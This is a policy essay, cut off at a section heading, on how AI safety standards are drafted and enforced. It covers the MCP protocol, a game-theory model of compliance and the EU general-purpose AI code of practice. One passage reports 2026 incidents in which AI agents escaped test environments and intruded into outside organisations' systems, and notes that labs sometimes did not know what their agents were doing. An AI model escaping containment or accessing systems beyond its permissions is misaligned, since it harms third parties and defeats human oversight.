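# Who writes AI safety standards: joint drafting by labs and government institutes, and the record of standards written by one side

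## What a safety standard is and what makes anyone follow it

A safety standard is a written specification of what a developer must do, measure or document to limit harm, precise enough that someone else can check it. Makers of electrical goods have worked to such standards for more than a century. Standards for the most capable AI systems are new and mostly voluntary. The companies that build these systems, known as frontier labs, want to write them, as do governments and the committees that already write standards for other industries. Some governments have set up testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

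Some of the most widely followed standards were written by one side. This is evidence against the plausible hypothesis that companies follow standards they drafted jointly with a public body and neglect standards that either side wrote alone. Joint drafting here means that both sides, or experts whom the public body appoints, can change the text before it is final. A unilateral standard is one whose text a single side controls, even if that side consults the other. To see why companies follow some unilateral standards, it helps to start with what a standard is and where its force comes from.

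### Principles, pledges, standards and laws

"AI systems should be safe" is a principle, and it is too vague for anyone to show that a company has violated it. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release has made a pledge, but hasn't said which tests it will run, how much effort it will put into them, or what result would stop the release. A standard specifies these details. A law adds the state's power to punish, and it may contain a standard, refer to an existing one, or do neither.

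Official definitions of a standard differ. The White House budget office, OMB (2016), in the circular that governs how American agencies use standards, includes rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods, along with test methods, definitions and management practices. It excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct. The international definition, which Croatia's standards body reproduces in HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, requires a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A lab's own safety policy, however detailed, does not meet the international definition, but it could meet the American one. The American definition is more useful here because finding out whether authorship matters requires comparing standards a lab wrote alone with jointly written ones, and the international definition would exclude the former.

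*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares how precisely four AI documents deal with hallucination, the tendency of a model to present false output as fact. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, doesn't mention hallucination and tells organisations to define and document their own checks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework names the problem and recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. STAR for AI, a cloud-security standard, has a general control on checking outputs. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, prescribes particular safeguards and makes certification depend on passing tests run by an outsider. The report discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, so the comparison deserves some caution, though readers can check it against the four texts.

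AIUC-1 is partly a performance standard, which sets a required result and leaves the method open, whereas a prescriptive standard fixes the method. Trout and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car, contrasting a measurement of its braking distance with a check that it has brakes. For an AI agent, a performance standard would measure how many attacks in a standard test get past its safeguards, which is a stronger test than checking whether it has any. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible.

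Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It ranges from a supplier's own declaration to inspection and certification by an outsider, and includes accreditation, which assesses whether those doing the checking are competent. OMB expresses no general preference among these. A supplier's declaration may be enough for a product that any buyer can test at home, but it gives less assurance about a model when only the developer knows what happened in training.

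### Who can write one, and how long it takes

Companies can write safety standards. They know their systems and can move fast, but they can also rewrite a standard when it becomes inconvenient. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) says private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose but do not follow the disciplines of formal standard-setting. Governments can also write standards. OMB calls the ones that agencies develop for government use "government-unique" standards. A public body can also appoint independent experts to draft the text while companies and others comment, as the European Commission did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI.

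To count as a voluntary consensus body under OMB's definition, a formal committee must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, give notice and time for objections, offer an appeals process, and reach consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. These safeguards apply only to those who take part. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, an early appeal for AI researchers to join the committees, noted that the leading labs were absent from them. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who later made a similar appeal, also warn that industry employees fill many of the seats, which raises the risk of capture.

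The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes the usual procedure in six stages. Someone proposes a standard, and the standards body decides whether it is needed and whether there are resources to write it. A working group of specialists drafts the text. Stakeholders vote and comment, and if the draft fails, it goes back for another round. The responsible committee then approves a final version, the body publishes it, and a review follows, generally within five years. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the main ballot lasts three months. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

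A training chart from Standards Norway allows up to 36 months for this process, from proposal to publication, on the default path. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in 36 months, growing about 500-fold. AIUC-1, by contrast, has a single private owner, which revises it every quarter. A committee could presumably move faster, but much of the delay consists of the notice periods and ballots that give its text legitimacy.

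### How a voluntary text gains force

The first safety standards for electrical goods in the United States were voluntary. In 1894 property insurers, alarmed by electrical fires, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards, tested products against them and certified the ones that passed. According to Trout and colleagues, the UL mark became a rough test of whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for it. Manufacturers that ignored UL lost customers.

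UL's standards gained legal force later. In late 1996 UL introduced standard 1699 for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the current when they detect dangerous sparking. The National Electrical Code, which another insurer-founded body drafts, began requiring them in 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. It is hard to say how much of the drop the devices caused, because wiring and appliances also changed over those years.

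A law or regulation can make an existing standard binding by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A private committee's text can therefore become a legal duty. In regulation and purchasing, American federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and they must report their reasons for any exception. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the typical American sequence as informal convergence among industry experts, then a formal standard, then law. In the European Union, a general law often comes first and harmonised standards then fill in the detail.

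Incorporating a standard into law can make the law expensive to read, because standards bodies often charge hundreds of dollars for a copy. OMB therefore asks agencies to consider whether people affected by a rule can read the standard. Trout and colleagues also worry that a legislature could lock in a premature or easily gamed standard.

A government can use its purchasing power to push labs to follow a standard without passing a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that governments require outside audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence, but concedes that procurement is unlikely to deal fully with the risks. Purchasing rules alone cannot stop a lab from selling a model to everyone else after a ministry refuses to buy it.

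Insurance worked well for enforcing electrical safety standards, but it looks weaker for frontier AI. In both cases, certification saves an insurer work, and a lapsed or false certificate can give it grounds to dispute a claim, as already happens with the ISO 27001 security standard in cyber policies. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that meaningful cover for catastrophic AI risks is not available by default, and there is almost no case law or loss data to price it. Trout and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about insurance, expect most clients to be companies that build on or deploy other firms' models. Insurers would then put pressure on frontier labs only indirectly, through those companies.

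Courts can also give a standard force. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and a recognised standard helps a judge or jury decide what reasonable care was. In American courts, certification would almost never settle that question on its own. Judges use the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Trout and colleagues expect those courts to look to NIST's framework rather than ISO 42001, because in cybersecurity they have favoured a free government document over a paid private one. If they are right, NIST's recommendations, which nobody can be certified against, may carry more weight in court than an auditable standard. Legislatures could change this by giving certified companies a legal defence.

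Pressure from peers can also lead developers to follow a standard. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an established standard gives outsiders a minimum against which to judge each developer, even with no law behind it. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which reviews voluntary lab commitments, observes that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to do the same. It also finds that labs define what safety means and then judge their own compliance, which leaves their peers little to examine. In a comment on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon, who wrote an earlier report on AI standards, raised a problem specific to the frontier, which is that standards mostly spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else and have trouble influencing the leaders themselves.

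### Why compatibility enforces itself and safety often does not

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format through which AI applications connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. It is an interoperability standard, which means it lets products from different makers work together. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, wrote it alone and released it in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it four months later, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described as notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers (programs that offer tools over the protocol) and lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the adopters. The Agentic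 AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

These figures come from the protocol's promoters. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed over half as low-value or abandoned. Still, the main rivals adopted a format that one of them had written, without a regulator, treaty or fine compelling them to.

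They did so because an application that departs from the format cannot connect. Each side tests the other whenever they connect, with almost no effort, and whichever side departed from the format is immediately worse off. The format also becomes more useful with each new user. OpenAI needed its products to reach the tools that others had already connected, whether or not it trusted Anthropic or admired its drafting.

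Security rules inside the same protocol have been followed less consistently. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. The sample therefore includes only servers that follow the opening exchange, and a server that didn't would be useless to any MCP application. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected, with no check on identity. One of these, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed over 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common method of granting one service access to an account on another. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server tested.

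The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional, so an open server can still conform to it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. The 119 came from 2,428 servers with OAuth, after the researchers had excluded those they could not test, so the rest may be better or worse. The difference in mechanism remains, because missing authorisation does not break the connection, and the person it harms is usually the customer whose data leaks some time later.

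Even compatibility standards are only partly self-enforcing. The 2025 measurement study found that many applications still used an older connection method after the protocol's maintainers had deprecated it, while adoption of its replacement had reached 27.9%. Developers don't have to switch as long as the old method works. In July 2026 the maintainers tightened the login rules, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a newly mandatory check on who issued a login credential. An application that skips this check would presumably still connect under normal conditions, so someone will have to verify that applications perform it.

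### Two labs and a penalty

A simple game shows why a safety standard may fail even when everyone would be better off if all followed it. Two labs each decide whether to comply with a burdensome standard. The numbers are illustrative and stand for whatever the labs value, such as revenue or a lead over the other lab.

| | Lab B complies | Lab B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A complies | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
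| Lab A does not comply | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If Lab B complies, Lab A gets 5 by complying and 6 by not complying. If B does not comply, A gets 1 by complying and 3 by not complying. A does better by not complying either way, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 3 when both could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Labs have no such incentive to break the MCP format, because a lab that does so loses its connections and gains nothing.

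Now suppose a lab expects a penalty *p* for breaking the standard. If its rival complies, breaking the standard yields 6 − *p*, which is worse than the 5 from complying once *p* exceeds 1. If its rival does not comply, breaking the standard yields 3 − *p*, which is worse than the 1 from complying once *p* exceeds 2. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes compliance the best choice whatever the rival does.

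An expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, and here it must exceed 2. If inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, the fine must exceed 8, since 0.25 × 8 = 2. That is more than the 6 a lab can earn in the best cell of the table, and a company may not have the money to pay it. If inspectors catch four breaches in five, a fine above 2.5 is enough, so better inspection can substitute for heavier fines. These thresholds are calculated for labs that are indifferent to risk and inspectors who never punish an innocent lab, and real labs and inspectors don't quite fit those descriptions.

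When the expected penalty *p* is between 1 and 2, each lab does what it expects the other to do. At a *p* of 1.5, a lab gets 5 by complying and 4.5 by cheating if its rival complies, but 1 by complying and 1.5 by cheating if its rival cheats. Joint drafting could help without changing the fine if it gave each lab good reason to believe the other would comply.

Repetition can also help. Suppose there is no fine, but the labs play the game every year, and each will abandon the standard for good after the other's first breach. Cheating then gains a lab 1 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year, so a lab is worse off cheating if it values next year more than a third as much as this one. This kind of peer pressure works only if the labs can see each other's breaches.

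### Adoption, compliance and the problem of causes

A company adopts a standard when it signs it or publicly states that it will follow it. It complies when it does what the standard requires, as shown by evidence that someone can check. Adoption is easy to count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. It also cites governance researcher Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives developers strong incentives to comply only superficially. In the game, a company gets the highest payoff, 6, by signing and then quietly not complying while its rival complies.

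Six questions keep these things apart from case to case:

- Who held the pen?
- Who paid for the work?
- What made the text binding, if anything did?
- Who adopted it?
- Who complied?
- Who checked?

The organizations that fund a standard can be different from the people who write it. When Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, eight companies paid $350,000 each. The Stack reports that this bought influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. Anthropic said that the protocol's maintainers would keep running it as before. One of the core maintainers, McCaffrey, works for Microsoft. MCP has passed from one company to several, but it remains a unilateral standard in the sense that matters here because no public body shares control of the text.

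Even with all six answers, it is hard to tell whether a standard succeeded because of who wrote it or because of how it was enforced. Suppose joint drafting lowers the cost of compliance by *s*, because engineers who know the systems remove expensive tests that reveal little. In the game, a lab now complies whatever its rival does once *p* + *s* exceeds 2. An observer who sees both labs comply cannot tell how much the penalty contributed and how much the drafting did.

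Joint drafting and enforcement probably tend to occur together. A government that can punish companies can more easily get them to help write a standard, and companies have more reason to help when they expect the standard to bind them. Companies may also comply with jointly written standards because they agreed to write down only what they already do. In that case, the standard would barely improve safety, even with excellent compliance.

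MCP and the UL standards both spread without a government co-author, which counts against any strong claim that joint drafting is necessary. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety, where a lab that breaches a standard doesn't lose a connection or, so far, its insurance. A fairer test would keep the same author and change the enforcement, or the reverse. The arc-fault standard comes close to the first kind of test, because UL wrote it and the electrical code required the devices three years later. Installation figures from before and after 1999 would give some idea of how much the requirement increased their use.

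## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to a test of the effect of enforcement alone, because its text stayed the same while the penalties behind it changed. Experts appointed by the European Commission finished the code in July 2025, after months of comments from the companies that would have to follow it. For about a year, companies could ignore it without risking a fine. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to punish breaches of the underlying law, and within weeks it was asking companies for evidence.

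### Broad duties and a code to fill them in

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, it regulates general-purpose models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

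Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

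None of this specifies which tests a company must run or how good the results must be, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice. The AI Office supervises these models for the Commission, and member states sit on the AI Board. Both bodies must ensure that the code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament. The AI Office may invite providers to follow the code. The Commission can also give it general validity across the EU through a formal act, unless a qualified majority of member states' experts rejects the draft act.

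CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out that the Act relies on harmonised standards for most other duties. European committees are behind schedule on those standards, and the code's drafters described it as a bridge until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

### Thirteen people with the pen

The AI Office issued an open call for participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, civil-society groups, copyright holders and academics, joined the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

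Only the five chairs and eight vice-chairs could write the code. The AI Office chose them from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Vice-chair Markus Anderljung had warned, with O'Keefe and Leung, about industry employees filling standards committees.

In each round the chairs published a draft, the groups met online, and participants commented at the meeting or in writing within two weeks. Providers of general-purpose models also met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. The Commission said it held these workshops because the code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised that the AI Office would keep the discussions transparent.

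The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text was due by 2 May and came out on 10 July. The drafters took nine months, a quarter of the time the Norwegian chart allows for an ISO standard.

They saved some of that time by not holding a ballot. In an ISO committee, members who dislike a draft can vote it down. Here a company could change the text only by persuading the drafters or the Commission, which together with the member states would judge whether the result was adequate. This is a rather weak form of joint drafting, because companies could influence the wording but not veto it.

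The text nonetheless changed a great deal. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had 22 measures, which the drafters planned to divide into sub-measures and key performance indicators. The indicators would be evidence that a company had met a sub-measure. The drafters wanted them to be specific and hard to game, and sketched how one might work: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with indicators Z to guide them. They had written few of the indicators and called the draft "light in detail".

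The third draft, in March, no longer had the indicators. LexisNexis (2025) summarised it as a shift from prescriptive rules towards expected results, to give providers room in how they achieved the code's aims. The draft had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for those whose models carry systemic risk. But a performance standard has to specify the result, and much of the draft fails to do so without indicators.

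### What the safety chapter asks for

The final code has 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers that sign them. The transparency chapter comes with a form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories must ensure that their web crawlers follow the standard file in which a website lists what crawlers may not collect, and that they do not bypass paywalls.

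The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement that opens the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the drafters say they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They also warn that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, which would extend the duties well beyond the companies they had in mind.

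A signatory to this chapter must first write a safety and security framework, its plan for managing systemic risk. The framework must define risk tiers and explain which level the company considers acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework must say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

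The signatory must then carry out the plan. Before release, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the total risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports all this to the AI Office. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in advance, such as after a given amount of training.

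The chapter is least strict about acceptance criteria, which each company chooses for itself. A signatory must justify its criteria and keep its framework at least at the state of the art, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to lax criteria. But two companies could set different criteria for the same risk and both follow the code. An inspector can easily check that a framework exists and is complete, but has to judge whether its criteria are strict enough, because the code sets no numerical threshold.

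Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Even this organisational duty has turned out to be unclear. In October 2026, more than a year after companies had begun to sign the code, the European Commission published a legal study of the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It contains a detailed checklist for the first of the commitment's three measures, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The checklist is close to what the abandoned indicators would have supplied.

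### External evaluation from draft to draft

One disputed measure was the use of outside evaluators, who test a model independently of the company that built it. The first draft put independent expert assessment in its own measure, number 17, separate from the company's assessment of its own adherence. Like most of that draft, the measure was an outline to be filled in later.

The second draft seems to have let companies avoid independent assessment fairly easily, judging from reactions to the third. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, complained in March 2025 that the drafters had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft. But it welcomed a change from the second draft that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from independent assessment. Some industry associations found these external risk assessments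 "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The think tank interface went further in the last round, asking for third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only for a company that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. It argued that few such assessors exist, and that new ones will enter the market only if they can be certain of demand.

The final text makes outside evaluation the default. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the two exemptions allowed by Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter. A company may skip outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, an exemption similar to one interface had proposed. It may also do so if its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, a comparison based partly on benchmark scores.

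The second exemption makes sense for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already tested. It could also be a large loophole, because two models with similar benchmark scores may behave quite differently when they run for hours as agents.

Civil-society groups got the default they had asked for, and companies kept a way to avoid the burden in some cases. The sequence of drafts doesn't establish whether this was a bargain or who persuaded whom, because hundreds of others were commenting at the same time.

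The drafters decided that outsiders should test the models, but the rule was still incomplete in 2026, when the regulator added some of the detail on how. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that the staff of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had sent companies guidance on how an external evaluation should be done, according to her remarks in October. She said the models had become harder to assess and that a proper evaluation needs expertise and enough time.

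### Two opposite complaints

Several members of the European Parliament objected to how the drafting ended, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, and Axel Voss. In a letter quoted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews, 2025), they alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on risk. Parliament had no say on these changes, they wrote, while most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

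As "reportedly" indicates, the letter is not first-hand evidence that companies saw the text early. The complaint about how the drafts were changing has better support. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, had already protested in its comments on the third draft that providers would have to disclose little more than contact details. The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of the same draft also supports the complaint.

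The technology industry made the opposite complaint. In a press release that Andrews quotes, the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that the final code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the Act, so companies that signed would carry a heavier burden than those that did not. The association conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, and its sharpest criticism was about copyright.

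Outside evaluation is a good example of what the industry had in mind. Article 55, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to evaluate their models and to attack them in tests, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Yet in November 2026 Virkkunen described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A defender of the code would answer that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which for the most dangerous models now includes independent testing. That reading is plausible, but it relies on the code or something like it to supply a requirement that the Act does not state.

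Both complaints can be right, because a text can add duties that legislators did not specify and still be weaker than its first draft.

When the code came out, Virkkunen replied that AI stakeholders had co-designed it and that it was "aligned with their needs". She was inviting companies to sign, and her words did little to reassure those who thought the companies had been too influential. The safety chapter's drafters acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. Benifei concluded that because companies had won concessions, they now had no excuse for failing to uphold the code.

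### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board published their finding that the code was adequate, along with a list of the first 26 signatories. These included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta had announced two weeks earlier that it would not sign. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also sided with European business leaders who feared that over-regulation would throttle the development and use of frontier models in Europe. These objections concerned the reach of the text rather than any particular safety test, and more workshops might not have resolved them.

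By April 2026 the European Commission's list had grown to 28 full signatories. By September eight of those were gone and AI Studio Delta had joined, which left 21 on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The eight were little-known signatories such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. The Commission gives no reason on the page for their departure.

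The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the code's success. Most signatories are not frontier companies, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. Among the few companies that chapter was written for, nearly every leading Western lab has signed at least that chapter, with Meta the obvious exception. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

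These companies signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, but they knew when enforcement would begin, and the Act would bind them whether they signed or not. They were choosing how to prove compliance with a law that already applied to them. Although their early signatures seem to support joint drafting, they don't show whether the companies would have accepted the same text if no law had applied.

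### What a signature buys

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code. The Commission promises that this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods of proof. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to keep the application of the code coherent. The taskforce lets them keep discussing the text's meaning with the regulator, which may prove valuable because the text is so open to interpretation.

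A company that followed the code could still have to defend itself if the AI Office concluded that it had broken the Act. The first draft contained a recital that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Adherence therefore offers less protection than following a harmonised standard, which carries a legal presumption of compliance.

A company that has not signed the code, or part of it, must prove its compliance with the AI Act by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". This applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, and to Meta on everything the code covers. Kroet reports that such companies can expect more inspections.

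The code still affects providers that did not sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in dealings with the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the office expects a provider either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office judges providers this way, it will measure Meta against the code even though Meta did not sign. This could be the code's most important effect, and it comes from the law rather than from providers' agreement.

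Any general-purpose model provider that breaks the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The expected penalty is much smaller if breaches are hard to find. If the AI Office caught one breach in ten and always imposed the maximum fine, a company would expect to lose 0.3% of turnover per breach, or €150 million in this example. A lab that believed a few months' lead was worth more than that would still expect to gain by cheating. The AI Office can also demand corrective steps and, as a last resort, the removal of a model from the market, which may deter a lab more than a fine.

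### The first four months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the AI Office dealt with providers informally, and Mätzler found its approach very cooperative. He dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August.

Virkkunen said that one set of requests, on safety, had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, had gone to about twenty companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, so the AI Office has not limited its questions to companies that signed the code.

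The copyright requests show some non-compliance with Article 53. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. It counts more than thirty of them, but Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives that figure for both sets of requests combined. The Commission has not published the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether signatories complied better than other companies.

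The best evidence on safety comes from accidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies had signed the code, which commits signatories to report serious incidents. Article 55 also requires such reporting.

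Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of its incident before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not have fined either company for failing to report until two days after that statement. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that signatories followed the code without the threat of a penalty, though both incidents had outside victims and would have been hard to keep quiet.

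The record since then is less favorable. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

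The drafters foresaw a version of this problem. They warned in a recital in the safety chapter that information about an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong. If Virkkunen is right, at least some companies have not done this well enough. An inspector who relies on a lab's reports will miss any incident the lab has not noticed.

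It is also unclear whether the Act covers such accidents, because it regulates products on the market and a model in a laboratory may not be one yet. Euronews raised this question about models that escape during testing in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and legal experts disagree on the answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

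The code's wording is broader. A signatory's framework must take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and risk assessment continues throughout development, before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to argue that a test run was outside the AI Office's remit. A fine would still require a breach of the Act. If a court took the narrow view, the industry would be right that the code exceeds the law on this point, where the extra reach is most useful.

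### What outsiders can check

Companies have published some accounts of their own compliance. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency lines up with the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The account helps readers find the relevant policies, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI follows them, because the company chose what to include and no outsider verified it.

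Signatories give the AI Office fuller evidence in confidence, through their frameworks and reports on the measures they have taken. The Act protects commercial secrets in these documents. Confidentiality makes sense because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But it also prevents rival labs from seeing one another's breaches, so they can exert little of the peer pressure that can sustain compliance in a repeated game.

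By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine against a provider of a general-purpose model and no finding on whether any signatory had complied with the safety chapter. It had published no assessment of the quality of companies' frameworks. There was no public count of how many signatories had used outside evaluators under Appendix 3.5 and how many had claimed an exemption. For most of the chapter, there is therefore no public evidence of compliance in the sense used here. There is evidence of adoption, some self-description by companies, and a mixed record on reporting incidents.

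Meta has not signed the code, but it faces the same law and regulator as signatories such as OpenAI and Google. If the AI Office published what it learned from each company, readers could eventually see whether the signatories test their models more thoroughly. The comparison would be imperfect, because a company that already had good practices would have found it easier to sign.

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups and researchers, including computer scientist Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to go further than requests for information. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, from evaluating models itself to taking them off the market.

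The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, governs how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission picks independent experts to help. The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* (2026). In 2025, the drafters had asked for such a channel and for an AI safety unit of 100 people. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as the example to follow in hiring, because it had recruited staff from the leading labs by paying well above usual government rates, though it had no regulation to enforce.

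## Formal standards committees in Europe and at ISO

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead of a code of practice for AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Two private bodies write these standards, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the first took legal effect 41 months later, whereas drafting the code took nine months. By the time that first standard took effect, in October 2026, the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to spell out.

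### How a consensus committee works

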